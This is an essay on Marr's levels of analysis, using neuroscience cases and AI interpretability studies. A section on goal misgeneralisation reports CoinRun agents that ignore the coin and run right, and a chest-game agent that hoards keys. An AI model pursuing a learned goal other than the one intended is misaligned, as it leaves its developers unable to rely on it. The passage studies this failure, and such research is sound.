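A researcher who recorded only the output cells, without knowing that they had anything to do with the eyes, would see their firing rise to a new rate and stay there. She could conclude that the cells preserve a trace of some earlier event, and she could look for the connections that keep them firing. But she couldn't tell whether they were storing an eye position, a remembered sound or a level of alertness.

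If she also recorded the inputs, she could compare many bursts and discover that the change in output depends on each burst's strength multiplied by its duration. She would then have found that the circuit integrates, without knowing that it controls the eyes. But she still could not explain why it integrates, or recognise some of its faults. For example, a slow decay in the steady firing is a fault in this circuit, because it makes the eyes drift when they should be held still, but the same decay would be correct in a circuit that is supposed to forget old inputs.

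The integrator is an easy case for the computational level. Experiments had already shown that it receives eye-velocity signals and produces eye-position signals, and Bechtel and Shagrir report that theorists then quickly inferred integration from the known relation between velocity and position. That inference depended on physiologists first finding out what the signals represented. The relation between velocity and position is also undisputed, whereas the account of the task in other research has been much less secure.

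Knowing what a system is for can also help researchers decide which measurements need explaining. Shagrir and Bechtel give an example from outside neuroscience. Physiologists spent about a hundred years trying to explain the heat that animals produce. Around 1930 they recognised that this heat was a waste product and could not power the animal's work. They soon stopped trying to explain it and turned to ATP, the molecule that stores energy in a form cells can use.

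### Mirror neurons and understanding an action

Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey acts to achieve a particular goal and when it watches another individual do so. Di Pellegrino and colleagues reported them in 1992 in the premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare movements. Researchers have since run many versions of the experiment on monkeys and people, using brain scans, scalp recordings and single-cell recordings. In most of these experiments, they look for neural activity that appears both when the subject pursues a goal and when the subject watches someone else do so.

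One popular interpretation is that these cells let the monkey understand what the other individual intends. The argument is that the cells' activity reveals the monkey's intention when the monkey acts, so the same activity must mean the monkey has understood the other's intention when it watches.

Krakauer and colleagues object that this experiment never tests whether the monkey understands anything. The researchers record cells firing while the monkey watches, then interpret the firing as understanding. Krakauer and colleagues want a separate behavioural test whose result could count against the hypothesis. For instance, a monkey might see someone reach towards one of two boxes, sometimes to take food from it and sometimes just to push it aside, and then choose a box for itself. If the reaches looked alike until the last moment, the monkey's choices would show whether it had worked out the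 goal. Researchers could then check whether mirror neuron activity predicted those choices.

Krakauer and colleagues also accuse researchers of attributing to a cell what only a whole animal can do. This objection is weaker, because someone who says that a cell understands an action could easily say instead that the cell helps the monkey understand it. But that claim would still need a behavioural test.

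A defender of the theory could reply that "understanding" an action only means distinguishing it by its goal. A cell that responds to grasping food, regardless of who does the grasping, does this, and perhaps the theory requires nothing more. This makes the theory more plausible, but it doesn't tell us what the monkey uses the information for. The monkey might use it to predict the other animal's next move, to choose its own response, or to learn a new way of getting food. The recordings alone are consistent with all of these tasks.

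Krakauer and colleagues also cite a 2009 review by Gregory Hickok, a critic of the theory, for the conclusion that studies of action understanding in patients don't support a role for mirror neurons. A defender could answer that other parts of the brain may take over after an injury, so it would be too strong to say the theory has mistaken the task. A more modest criticism is that researchers adopted an account of the task before testing it, and recording from more mirror neurons in the same kind of experiment could not make up for this.

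### What electric fish sense when they hunt

Studying the behaviour of weakly electric fish led to a discovery about the brain. These fish produce an oscillating electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing how the objects distort it. When two fish discharge at the same frequency, their fields interfere, so they change their frequencies to avoid jamming each other.

Watanabe and Takeda (1963) found a simple way to produce this response in the laboratory. They picked up a fish's field in a small tank, shifted its frequency slightly and fed it back to the fish, which reliably changed its own frequency. Because experimenters could control the signal precisely, they could describe the behaviour in full. Walter Heiligenberg later traced the circuit behind it from sensory input to motor output. Krakauer and colleagues consider his account perhaps the most complete of its kind for any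 vertebrate.

After this success, researchers usually kept studying electric fish by distorting the field across the whole body. But prey is small and distorts the field over only part of the body. The fish treat whole-body distortions as communication signals, so a researcher who used such distortions to learn how fish locate prey would be studying the brain's response to a different task.

To find out what a hunting fish senses, Malcolm MacIver, one of Krakauer's co-authors, and other researchers tracked fish in three dimensions as they caught prey. They used models checked against data to calculate the signals reaching the brain during the hunt. When experimenters began to apply small, local distortions like those caused by prey, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that processes local distortions differently from whole-body ones.

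The earlier recordings were accurate but could not have revealed this difference, because the experiments used only one kind of signal. Experimenters can vary an electric field in many ways, and the study of hunting gave them a reason to try a local distortion. Someone might have tried one by chance and discovered the filter without studying hunting. Krakauer and colleagues even allow that the jamming response may first have been discovered as a reaction to an artificial stimulus.

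### Why people with Parkinson's disease move slowly

Parkinson's disease kills cells that supply dopamine to the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and one of its main symptoms is slow movement. Drugs that restore dopamine partly relieve this slowness. But as Krakauer and colleagues point out, knowing a cause of the symptom and having a treatment for it doesn't explain why losing dopamine makes people slow.

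In *Why Don't We Move Faster?*, Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer (2007) compared two explanations for why people with Parkinson's disease move slowly. The first was that patients slow down to stay accurate. Everyone is less accurate at high speed, and if the disease made this problem worse, slowing down would be a sensible way to compensate. The second was that patients are more reluctant to spend the energy that a fast movement requires.

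Seven patients and seven healthy people of similar age reached for targets 6, 12 or 16 centimetres away, with the arm supported by an air-cushioned sled. Each block of trials required a peak speed within a certain range, from 17–37 centimetres a second in the slowest blocks to 77–97 in the fastest. Subjects had to keep trying until they had made 20 movements in the correct range, so the researchers could compare the two groups' accuracy at matching speeds and count how many attempts each group needed.

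The patients reached all the required speeds and were as accurate as the healthy subjects, which counts against the first explanation. But they needed more attempts, especially for movements with rapid acceleration. The researchers used acceleration as a measure of how much energy a movement takes. The effect was stronger in patients with more severe symptoms. Mazzoni and colleagues concluded that the disease changes how the brain weighs the effort of a movement against its benefits. On their account, patients unconsciously choose to move slowly even though they can move faster.

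In 2015 Panigrahi and colleagues studied mice that gradually lose their dopamine cells. The mice had to move against a load to get a reward. As the cells died, the mice's movements became less vigorous, meaning slower or smaller, and activity in the striatum tracked vigour less closely. A drug that restored dopamine improved both the movements and the neural signal. Dudman, a co-author of the mouse study, and Krakauer note in *The basal ganglia* (2016) that using light to suppress striatal cells during a movement also slowed the mice.

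Krakauer and colleagues argue that we need the human experiment to interpret the mouse results. The mouse study shows that activity in the striatum affects vigour, but the idea that dopamine changes the cost of effort comes from studying how patients behave. Their argument is reasonable, but it also makes the mouse study weak evidence for the effort account, because suppressing striatal cells might make effort seem more costly or simply weaken the commands to the muscles.

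More recent work suggests that the effort account is too simple. Herz and Brown (2023), in *Moving, fast and slow*, point out that people normally move at close to the speed that uses the least energy, so moving very slowly wastes energy. People with Parkinson's disease also use more energy than others when walking, and they are slow to relax their grip as well as to tighten it. We would not expect this if they were trying to save energy.

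Herz and Brown also doubt that patients with severe symptoms could move as fast as Mazzoni's seven patients did, at least without medication. And when patients tap a finger repeatedly, their taps become slower and smaller. A change in how they judge effort would explain this only if each tap seemed to take more effort than the last. It seems more likely that they have trouble making the effort at all. Herz and Brown suggest that patients may find it hard to switch between holding still and moving, and that this adds to the total effort of a movement. They admit that being unable to make an effort and being unusually sensitive to effort would usually look the same.

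In *Motivational Modulation of Self-Initiated and Externally Triggered Movement Speed*, patients moved 8 to 9 per cent faster when they faced a possible electric shock, so they were able to move faster than they did without the threat. Healthy people also sped up, by 13 to 15 per cent, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The experiment therefore gives no special reason to think that patients are slow because they lack motivation.

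Studies of dopamine have ruled out some versions of the effort account. In *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025) trained mice to press a lever with one forelimb. Losing dopamine cells on the opposite side of the brain, which controls that limb, impaired the presses much more than losing them on the same side. This suggests the mice had not simply lost interest in acting or in the reward. The drug levodopa restored vigorous pressing by raising dopamine to a steady level, without bringing back its rapid fluctuations. In healthy mice, brief increases or decreases in dopamine did not measurably change vigour.

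If dopamine sets the cost of effort, it probably does so through a steady background level, and the cost must be specific to movement. The results of Liu and colleagues are also compatible with the simpler idea that a steady supply of dopamine lets the striatum amplify commands to the muscles. The best reason to include the computational level here is therefore that it led researchers to a question they could not answer from the loss of dopamine. The effort account is one proposed answer, and experiments on behaviour and the brain have given us reasons to revise it.

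### Facts about the world that nobody has noticed

Researchers often have to discover the facts they need for a computational analysis by studying animals in their surroundings. Bechtel and Shagrir criticise Marr for being too optimistic about what such an analysis requires. His collaborator Poggio showed this optimism even more plainly when he wrote in 1981 that computational analysis required only general knowledge about the physical world, such as the fact that two solid objects can't be in the same place at once.

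The psychologist James Gibson, who Marr thought had come closest to a computational theory of perception, studied what a moving animal can learn from light. For example, an animal approaching an object at a steady speed can estimate when it will arrive by dividing the size of the object's image by the rate at which the image is growing. If the image is 2 degrees wide and growing by 1 degree a second, the animal will arrive in about 2 seconds. It doesn't need to know the object's size or distance, or its own speed. Lee and Reddish (1981) used a quantity of this kind to study how gannets time their dives into the sea. A theorist who relied on general knowledge might well have assumed that the bird first had to work out its height.

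Research on the brain can also change our view of the task. In 1983 Mishkin, Ungerleider and Macko distinguished two pathways that lead from the primary visual cortex, one for identifying objects and one for locating them. Milner and Goodale argued in 1995 that the second pathway helps guide action. Marr had concentrated on how vision tells us what and where objects are. Shagrir and Bechtel think research on the mechanism was needed to reveal that vision has at least two components, which earlier accounts of the task had not distinguished.

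## What a complete record of the parts leaves unexplained

Neuroscientists usually record from a small share of an animal's cells, so a reductionist could blame their mistakes on missing data. On this view, a brain's function might become obvious once every cell and connection was recorded. Researchers can test this idea on systems whose parts are already mapped. The results were poor on a computer chip, but researchers have been able to predict a good deal from the fruit fly's wiring.

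### A chip with every transistor mapped

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, all of one kind. Their map was accurate enough for a simulation of the chip to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. They could record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with the cells of a human brain.

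Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next. An instruction might tell it to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The circuit that does this contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this account.

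The first analysis used an algorithm designed to find cell types in brains to sort the transistors in one region of the chip by their connections. One of the resulting groups holds stored values in step with the chip's clock. Two others mostly serve as inverters, which turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, and another controls the registers' access to a shared data line. These groups reflect differences in how the circuit uses its transistors, but a biologist would have called them cell types, even though the chip has only one type of transistor. The sorting also doesn't show what the circuit does with the values it stores.

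Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, stopped two in 200, and stopped only one in 186. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) None of the transistors is specific to one game, though a neuroscientist with results like these might conclude that some are specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any program can use. If only Donkey Kong happened to need a certain carry before its first frame, damage to the transistor responsible would stop only Donkey Kong, though a fourth game might need the same carry.

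Brown (2014) had already imagined a study like this in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the ones with faulty displays all have damage to the video card. She is right that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

Neuroscientists often describe a cell by its tuning curve, which plots its firing rate against some feature of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared a transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel the chip had displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a particular brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five examples they published is directly related to the brightness of a pixel. The tuning probably arose because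 the chip's operations and the screen both changed between stages of the game.

Two other analyses gave results much like those from brains. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated all of them as independent predicted the group's activity badly. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in nerve cells and often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. Jonas and Kording also averaged activity over patches of the chip, as brain scans do with tissue. Each patch had its own rhythms, and the mixture of frequencies resembled one that some researchers take as a sign that the brain organises itself into a "critical" state. On the chip, these rhythms are by-products of running the program. If a device this simple produces the same statistics as a brain, finding them in a brain tells us little about how the brain works.

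Granger causality tests whether one signal's past helps predict a second signal, beyond what the second signal's own past allows. Applied to five regions of the chip, it correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, and that the instruction decoder affects a set of status bits. When the chip ran Donkey Kong, it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Someone who didn't already know the design could not have told which results were correct.

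Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all the transistors as six patterns that rise and fall over time. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This was probably the most successful analysis, since the chip does use both signals. But they recognised the two signals by comparing the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. A researcher without that list would have had only six unlabelled patterns to interpret, and even identifying the clock would leave them far from discovering that the chip carries out instructions.

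Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods may fail to produce understanding however much data they are given. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes the same point in Marr's terms, arguing that the study had all the data it needed but lacked a prior theory of which structures play which computational roles. Jonas and Kording agree that theory would have helped, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one, but they didn't carry out that search. Their experiment therefore shows that several methods failed without a theory of the task, but not that those methods would have worked with one.

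### Whether the games were a fair test

The audience was split when Jonas presented the study at a workshop at MIT, and some people said they had had the same idea years earlier, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

Krakauer and colleagues welcomed the result but objected that the study never examined behaviour. The chip ran for ten seconds with nobody playing, and in the lesion experiments it only had to draw one frame. Jonas and Kording had little choice, because their simulation was too slow to play and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that connects a joystick. Still, the lack of behaviour makes the study a weaker test of neuroscience. A good experimenter would have varied the input, for instance by moving the joystick left and right and looking for transistors that responded differently.

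Krakauer and colleagues also make the bolder claim that even a complete recording of a person playing a whole game, analysed with better methods, would not have revealed how the chip works, because the researchers would have had no hypothesis about which of countless patterns mattered. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the positions of the game's figures on the screen, the scores and the responses to the joystick, and only then ask how the chip produces them. If they are right, their objection makes the study stronger evidence that the computational level is needed, but the experiment didn't test this prediction.

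Their engineer could also go wrong by relying on an account of the task that is right for the game but wrong for the chip. Donkey Kong is a program, and the chip will run any program written for it. If she studied only the game, she might decide that something must keep track of how high a figure has jumped, and search the chip for the part that does it. No such part exists, because the same circuits handle the height at one moment and the score at the next. The chip's own task is to carry out whatever instructions it reads. She would be more likely to discover this by comparing several games or running short programs of her own. Jonas and Kording also wanted control over the code so that they could isolate one computation at a time.

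Other replies focused on method. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) took the study as a sign that neuroscience needs a formal definition of reverse engineering. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) asked whether damaging one part at a time was itself the problem. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, far below the human average of 1,652 but well above the 148 points of random play.

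When the researchers removed one neuron at a time, neuron 0 seemed not to matter. Yet cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. They then removed many combinations of neurons and calculated how much each neuron added to the score on average across those combinations. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network.

Single lesions can therefore mislead even when the system is performing a real, scored task, and combined lesions can correct some of the errors. But even a better ranking of the parts doesn't explain what each part does. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine neuron 0's connections to find out what it was doing, and they traced its importance to the way two neurons inhibited themselves and each other.

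### What wiring predicts in worms and flies

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. They also know its genome and cell types. Krakauer and colleagues still call our understanding of how these parts produce the worm's behaviour "frustratingly incomplete".

The worm differs from the chip because a map of its connections, or connectome, is not a complete record of its nervous system. The map leaves out most of the cells' electrical properties, as well as chemical signals that spread outside the synapses. Recordings from worms show that the wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads from cell to cell. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites this as evidence that signals outside the synapses matter. If so, part of what is missing in the worm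 belongs to the implementation level, and more facts about the parts could supply it.

Shiu and colleagues' work on the fruit fly is the best evidence that wiring can reveal function. They simulated a fly's brain from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron in the model works the same way, adding up its inputs, gradually losing charge, and firing when its voltage reaches a threshold. Its effect on another neuron depends on how many synapses connect them and on whether its transmitter, predicted from images of the cell, excites or inhibits. Shiu and colleagues did not train the model to do anything, and they took its electrical constants from earlier work, except for the strength per synapse, which they could adjust.

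In simulations of a fly's brain, activating the neurons that detect sugar also activated the motor neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. One of these, MN9, lifts the tube's largest segment. It fired in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled connection strengths.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It missed four other types that had this effect. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but always guessing "no effect" would have been right 87 per cent of the time, because most types had no effect. The model's 10 successes out of 11 are more impressive, and so is its 84 per cent accuracy on predictions outside this screen.

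Researchers even used the model to correct a belief about what some cells are for. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. In experiments on real flies, activating the neurons likewise made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar but did not stop them from responding to strong sugar.

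A second test involved two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Both connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this cell, and recordings confirmed it, although one would expect both groups to activate it based on the synapse counts. The second group also excites cells that seem to inhibit the grooming cell, which is hard to notice without simulating the whole circuit.

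These results count against the idea that function is always hard to infer from hardware. Shiu and colleagues had no theory of the steps by which a fly's brain weighs one taste against another, yet they predicted which cells matter and how several tastes combine. For Ir94e, studying the hardware first led to a better account of the function, the order of research Buzsáki recommends.

They still relied partly on the computational level, though. They chose feeding partly because earlier experiments had identified the neurons that detect tastes and the ones that move the proboscis. Without those labels, the simulation would only have shown activity spreading between cells, and nobody could have said that the fly was tasting or eating. The wiring also doesn't explain why a fly should refuse sweet food that also tastes bitter. To explain that, we need to know that bitter substances are often poisonous.

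The model failed where the map lacked information. In the model, neurons are silent until something excites them, so it can't represent a cell that works by releasing others from constant inhibition. This may be why it was wrong about a cell type called Phantom. It was also wrong about Usnea, which seems to rely on a slower kind of chemical signal. Here too, fixing the errors requires more detail about the implementation.

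### What a task adds to the wiring

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) measured how much knowing the task adds to a wiring diagram. The team modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring diagram supplied the connections but left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell reacts. The team set these by training the model to estimate how each part of the image was moving in video clips. They built the model without recordings of neural activity, so they could compare its predictions with 26 earlier studies.

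Many cells in the fly's visual system respond more to increases in brightness than to decreases, or the reverse. The typical prediction of Lappalainen and colleagues' ten best models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also correctly predicted that two families of cells, T4 and T5, respond to motion in particular directions.

They then took away one source of information at a time. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted preferences for brightness accurately, but they predicted preferences for direction badly. Models given only which types of cell connect, and not which individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly even after training.

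The wiring alone was enough to account for preferences for brightness, which seem to depend mainly on which connections excite and which inhibit. It was not enough to account for motion detection, which also depends on timing. The circuit has to compare the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier, and the map contains no timings. Training on the task supplied values that made the comparison work.

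Even wiring and a task together did not determine how every cell type behaves. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models, which disagreed about a cell type called T4c. It preferred upward motion in some models, downward motion in others, and neither in a third group. The three groups had almost equal average errors on the task, at 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. In real flies T4c prefers upward motion, which rules out the other two groups. The remaining models were also right about two of the cell types that send signals to T4c.

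Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) reached a similar conclusion about networks in general, that a connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, they gave two networks the same connections but different cell and synapse properties, and trained one to reproduce the activity of the other. According to a seminar abstract on this work listed by World Wide (2024), recording a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity the connectome leaves, and the theory can help researchers choose which neurons to record.

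This evidence for the claim about Marr's levels is mixed. In the motion circuit, knowing the task gave researchers information that the wiring did not. But they knew the task because physiologists had studied these cells for years, and the circuit also contributes to other kinds of vision that the model leaves out. Some of the remaining uncertainty could not have been removed by knowing the task or having a better theory, because it required more recordings of the parts.

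In June 2026 a team published a map of the fruit fly's nervous system that joins the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and covers about 160,000 neurons. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, the team found that local circuits often control a behaviour without a command from the brain.

Some groups have also connected simulated brains to simulated bodies. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that an emulation of a whole fly brain was driving a virtual fly through several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model was based on the one by Shiu and colleagues, and that Eon had not released the new part, which linked the brain to the body. In September, videos of fly connectomes playing computer games spread online. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies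 playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the projects with available code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a project that played a rhythm game said the system was fitted so closely to a single track that it made little use of its visual input.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton and colleagues, 2026) attached the connectome of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to turn the signals of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated body walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that a simulation models the brain correctly. Shiu and colleagues had better evidence for their model because they tested its predictions about particular cells in living flies.

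### Testing methods where the answer is known

Jonas and Kording hoped researchers would try new methods on the chip, where they could check the results against a known design. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, did this with methods that infer which parts influence which. They disturbed each distinct transistor in turn and noted which others changed almost immediately. In one stretch of activity, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were linked this way. They then trained a network to recognise the linked pairs from ordinary recordings and tested it on transistors left out of the training.

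On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network averaged 0.48 on Donkey Kong, compared with 0.13 for Granger causality. It did about as well on the other two games, although it had trained only on Donkey Kong. So Granger causality had failed partly because it missed information that was in the recordings. But the new method needs many known examples to learn from, which would be hard to get from a brain. And knowing that one transistor affects another is not enough to identify an adder. The influences also varied over time, with one transistor changing many others at one moment and hardly any at another.

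Lappalainen and colleagues tested their approach in a similar way, on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They pretended to know only a network's task and which of its units were connected, trained a copy with the same connections, and compared the activity of matching units. When the original network had only 10 per cent of the possible connections, the typical correlation was 0.85. At 80 per cent it fell to 0.38, because a densely connected network can do the same task in more ways. When they also used estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was.

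Researchers would like to recover the algorithm a language model uses. To test a method for doing so, they need a network whose algorithm they already know. Sun and Toneva trained networks on algorithms they had written themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) instead describes a compiler that writes a short program, such as one that sorts a list, directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Anyone can then check an interpretability method's findings against the program. But unlike trained weights, compiled weights are mostly zeros and keep each concept separate, so a method that works on a compiled model may fail on an ordinary one.

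To get closer to ordinary models, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to follow a chosen algorithm for *InterpBench*. During training they applied activation patching and penalised the network when its output didn't change as the algorithm's would. They also trained the components outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. They scored automatic circuit-finding methods on whether they identified the right components. A method with a perfect score would give something like a correct list of the transistors in one of the chip's adders, and someone would still have to work out that those transistors perform addition.

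A 2025 benchmark called *MIB*, by Mueller and colleagues, comes closer to testing this. Part of it measures whether a method can locate a particular variable inside a language model, such as the carry in an addition. The most successful method was one that researchers train to find a variable they specify in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which extract features without a specified variable, did no better than the network's raw activity. This fits Jonas and Kording's remark about adders, since the search went best when researchers already knew what to look for. With an unfamiliar network, they have to propose the variable themselves, and they may start from the wrong idea of what the network is doing.

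## How researchers can be wrong about the task a neural network solves

Researchers can be wrong about what a neural network is doing even though its designers chose what to train it for. Biologists studying a fly have no such known objective to start from. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* treats knowing the training objective as an advantage of the computational level in AI research, because researchers can use an objective they understand to reason about behaviour they don't.

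A network's training objective may differ from the task its designers intended, and the network may have learned something different from both. Suppose a school trains a network on old essays until its marks agree with the teachers' marks. The training objective is agreement with those marks, while the intended task is to judge how good an essay is. If the teachers tended to give longer essays higher marks, the network may have learned little more than to count words. Its learned function is the mapping from any essay to the mark the network would give it, including essays unlike any in the training set.

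Training only checks a network's answers on the training examples, and many functions agree on those examples but differ on other inputs. The network's designers therefore have to run experiments to find out which function it learned.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and hazards, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. The network earned 10 points for collecting the coin and none for anything else, so the objective matched the intended task. But in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

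When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles on the way, so it had kept its skills. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and they distinguish the reward from the agent's "behavioural objective", the goal it appears to pursue.

In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023) compared such an agent with a program that chose randomly among three ways of moving right. The random program got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time. The trained agent's success rate was only 3.63 percentage points higher, perhaps just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

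When the coin is always on the right, "collect the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so training did not favor either one. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level could later find it anywhere in a level.

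The idea that the agent had learned to "go right" was itself a guess about the learned function. Langosco and colleagues tested it against the possibility that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent kept going through.

The network also outputs an estimate of how much reward is still to come, which training uses to improve the choice of actions. Across 950 images from the game, this value estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run in which the agent passed through a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the value estimate would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall, and been wrong about where the agent went.

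In *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a similar network, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found features in one layer that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and other objects, and traced how these features affected the value estimate. Coins raised the estimate. At one point it jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin.

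To check their interpretation of the buzzsaw feature, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. But the researchers did not run a similar check on the coin, which was always at the end of their levels.

Langosco's team later ran the network from that study on levels with moved coins, and it too ignored the coins. When they applied the earlier study's tools to such levels, the coin generally no longer appeared as a positive sign. The two results are not fully comparable, because the altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game. The team also identified the features anew on the altered levels, so they could have missed a weak effect of the coin.

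The finding that the network detects coins can still be correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent uses the coin detector to locate its goal. Hilton and colleagues did not claim this, though anyone who assumes that an agent rewarded for coins is looking for coins could easily infer it. Moving the coin tests the agent's behaviour and requires no access to the network's internals.

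An agent with the wrong goal can be hard to tell from one that is simply failing. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a rule with no goal. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that went to where the goal used to be was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

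In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

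### What image classifiers recognise

Image classifiers are a harder case, because researchers still disagree about what these systems have learned. Most of the evidence concerns convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. Researchers often train them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training objective is to label each photograph correctly, and the intended task is to recognise objects.

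Many researchers used to think that these networks recognised objects by their shapes. They thought early layers found edges, later layers combined the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers put the parts together into a car. Images of what activated the later layers often showed parts of objects, which seemed to confirm this.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant as an Indian elephant. Across 1,280 such images, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 77.9 per cent of ResNet-50's answers matched the texture, while 95.9 per cent of people's answers matched the shape.

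The objective allows this because small details are enough to identify most of the photographs. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches were arranged, included the right label in its top five predictions for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. The standard version did so for 92.9 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. Its preference for shape rose from 22 to 81 per cent, although its architecture was the same.

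For several years, a researcher might have corrected the account of the task from "recognises shapes" to "recognises textures" and relabelled the network's units to match. That correction could also have been a mistake. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the design of the test helped to produce the result. The "texture" in the mixed images also carried colours and bits of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so the network had more of it to find. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

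Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy ResNet-50 kept. They weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while preserving edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid mostly destroys an object's overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts.

| What the researchers disrupted | Accuracy ResNet-50 kept | Accuracy people kept |
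|---|---|---|
| Texture | 80% | 98% |
| Overall shape | 83% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 76% |

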